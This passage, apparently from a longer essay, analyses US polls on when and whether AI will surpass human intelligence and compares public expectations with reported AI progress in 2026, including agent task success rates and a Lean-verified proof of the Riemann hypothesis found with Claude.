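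An answer near 50% is somewhat suspect because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. The answers for 2028 also varied, with a quarter of respondents giving 30% or less and a quarter giving 70% or more. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov supplied the weights for GovAI's survey, so it is probably not a fully independent check on YouGov's poll. Still, the public expected machines to catch up far sooner than experts did. When GovAI pooled the forecasts with a method from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the public gave even odds by 2026 and the researchers by 2061. The researchers had a stricter definition, but GovAI doubted that this could explain the 35-year gap.

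In July 2023, 54% of respondents in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a US advocacy group, expected artificial general intelligence within five years. The term usually means AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks. GovAI's figure is also 54%, but this is a coincidence, because it is the probability its median respondent gave rather than a share of respondents. Both forecasts are for about 2028.

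*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll for the consultancy Public First that asked when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely to be first developed. 55% gave a date before the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier, and 28% said it had already been developed. The 55% seems to include them, in which case only about 27% expected it between 2024 and 2039.

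These three polls largely clear up what respondents took "eventually" to mean in YouGov's question. So many Americans gave dates within a decade or two that most of those who answered "likely" in April 2023 probably weren't thinking of the distant future.

Poll answers depend partly on how people define intelligence. In the survey by Dupont and colleagues, over 40% of respondents thought that a machine without emotions could not match human intelligence. Someone with that view could see AI pass every exam and still answer that it was less intelligent than people.

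A stronger claim can attract more agreement than a weaker one. In a Yahoo and YouGov poll from October 2025, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. That is slightly more than the 60% who said in March 2025 that AI would become more intelligent than people or already was, and well above the 54% who said so in spring 2026. Yet losing control this way should be less likely than AI overtaking people, since AI could overtake people and remain under control. Perhaps the mention of control reminds people of a familiar story, much as naming a cause of extinction does.

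### Comparing machines with people today

Questions about the present avoid the problem of dates, but the results vary just as much. In August 2023 Morning Consult found for the news site Axios that 34% of Americans thought humans were smarter than AI, 22% thought AI was smarter and 16% thought they were equal. Humans led by 12 points in that poll, but AI led by four in July 2026, when YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking with the average person's. Part of the change may come from the wording, because the average person is an easier standard for AI to meet.

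In July 2026, YouGov also asked people how AI compared with themselves, and more said AI was better at thinking than said it was worse. Of the 14 individuals in that part of the survey, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson ranked ahead of AI, by 27% to 23%.

The table shows how many Americans, in six polls, said that machines had already reached the standard in the question.

| Standard | Poll | Already reached |
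|---|---|---|
| AI more intelligent than people | YouGov, spring 2026 | 10% |
| A technology more intelligent than people | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 19% |
| AI smarter than humans | Morning Consult, August 2023 | 22% |
| Computers more intelligent than people | YouGov, April 2023 | 27% |
| AI as smart as a human | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | 28% |
| AI better at thinking than the average person | YouGov, July 2026 | 33% |

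Time does not explain the order, because the two lowest figures come from 2026 and the next three from earlier years. The lowest and the highest come from the same company's panel within four months of each other. Many people evidently think AI beats the average person but not "people". The format probably contributed too, because respondents in spring 2026 had to pick "it already is" from a list whose other options described how likely something was to happen.

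The second row comes from YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which repeated the intelligence question but replaced "artificial intelligence (AI)" with "a technology". In that poll, 65% said this was likely (46%) or had already happened (19%), compared with 54% for AI about a month later. The figure for "a technology" should be at least as high as the figure for AI, because AI is a technology. But the 11-point gap is more than twice its margin of error, and it is hard to name another technology that might become more intelligent than people. Some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary computers. Earlier questions in the spring 2026 poll may also have lowered the 54% for AI.

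YouGov has also asked about robots twice a year since January 2021, longer than it has asked the intelligence question. Respondents choose the statement they most agree with. According to Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), the statements include that "most robots" are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to surpass humans, and that they never will. This question is a poor substitute for one about AI because most robots are machines like factory arms and vacuum cleaners, so someone who thinks a chatbot is smarter than any human could consistently reject the first statement. The doubling since 2022 that YouGov has reported concerns computers and does not conflict with the fall in "already" answers about AI since 2024.

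Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) repeated questions from 2023 about how well AI does certain tasks compared with people. Americans still rated AI worse at every task included in both years, but by smaller margins. The share calling AI worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Nearly all of that shift went to "about as well" rather than "better". The share calling AI better rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. A more favorable view of AI in general can't explain the improvement, since the share who thought AI did more harm than good barely changed, from 40% in 2023 to 39% in 2026.

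### What people expect in ten years

YouGov has also asked how AI compares with professionals at a range of tasks, now and a decade from now. The next table gives the share who said AI was or would be better, from YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), its August 2025 survey, and its *AI* (2026). YouGov did not publish ratings of AI's present abilities from the 2023 survey.

| Task | June 2023: in ten years | August 2025: now | August 2025: in ten years | Spring 2026: now | Spring 2026: in ten years |
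|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 55% | 42% | 57% | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 42% | 29% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 37% | 20% | 32% | 22% | 31% |
| Scientific research | 36% | 24% | 34% | 26% | 28% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 16% | 23% | 14% | 22% |

In spring 2026, 34% of Americans said AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37% said it would be in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. Across all 22 tasks on the list, the share rating AI better was on average only four points higher for the future than for the present, and for translation it was two points lower, so taken literally, Americans expected almost nothing to change by 2036.

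They probably did not mean that. In August 2025, when YouGov asked about the future first, the average difference was almost ten points for the ten tasks it asked about both ways. In spring 2026, when it asked about the present first, the average difference for the same tasks was less than four points. Someone who has just rated AI "somewhat worse" at a task may well repeat the answer a minute later without thinking much about the extra decade. Counting only "better" answers also hides some of the progress people expected. For example, 54% said AI was worse than professionals at driving now, but only 41% said it would be worse in ten years.

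Even so, ten points in ten years is not much. And the share expecting AI to be better at software in a decade was lower in spring 2026 than in June 2023, although the decade that the 2026 respondents were asked about ends three years later.

### Whether the expectation has come true

Nobody can check whether the expectation in the 2023 poll was right, because YouGov's question had neither a date nor a test. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts that did have dates and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

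This seems to contradict GovAI's survey, in which the public expected powerful AI decades before the experts did. The most likely explanation is that people vaguely believe machines will soon overtake us, without forming expectations about particular tasks. The public told pollsters that AGI was a few years away, but also thought AI would be barely better at programming in 2036 than in 2026.

That second expectation looks badly wrong given what AI can do in late 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) reported on tasks that its staff give to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out work on their own. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, just before YouGov's spring survey. These are one company's tasks, and succeeding at a task is not the same as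 being better than a professional. But the success rate doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that almost nothing will change in a decade.

AI has gone further in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day YouGov asked whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best mathematicians can't, though it already could (*Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems that*, 2026).

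If "more intelligent than people" means better than the average person at factual questions and hard, well-defined problems, the answer is now yes. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. Most people would struggle with such questions even in a subject they had studied. If the phrase means better than the best experts, the answer is yes for some problems in mathematics, though Alpöge guided much of the approach and one could reasonably credit the proof to both Alpöge and the AI.

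AI still doesn't surpass people at expert work in general. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and they succeeded at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. AI also doesn't meet the strictest readings of the question, which require it to surpass people at everything or outdo humanity working together. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis built on generations of human mathematics.

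Creativity is more disputed. In July 2026 Americans still tended to rate humans as more creative than AI, but a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years is surely creative in some sense. No test of performance could settle the question for people who think intelligence requires feelings.

GovAI's definition comes closest to a fair test because it specifies both the tasks and the people. AI does not meet it yet, because "almost all" economically relevant tasks include a lot of physical work, as well as the research tasks that OpenAI's agents still fail. The pooled forecast of a 50% chance by 2026 therefore looks somewhat early, but the median respondent's 54% was for 2028.
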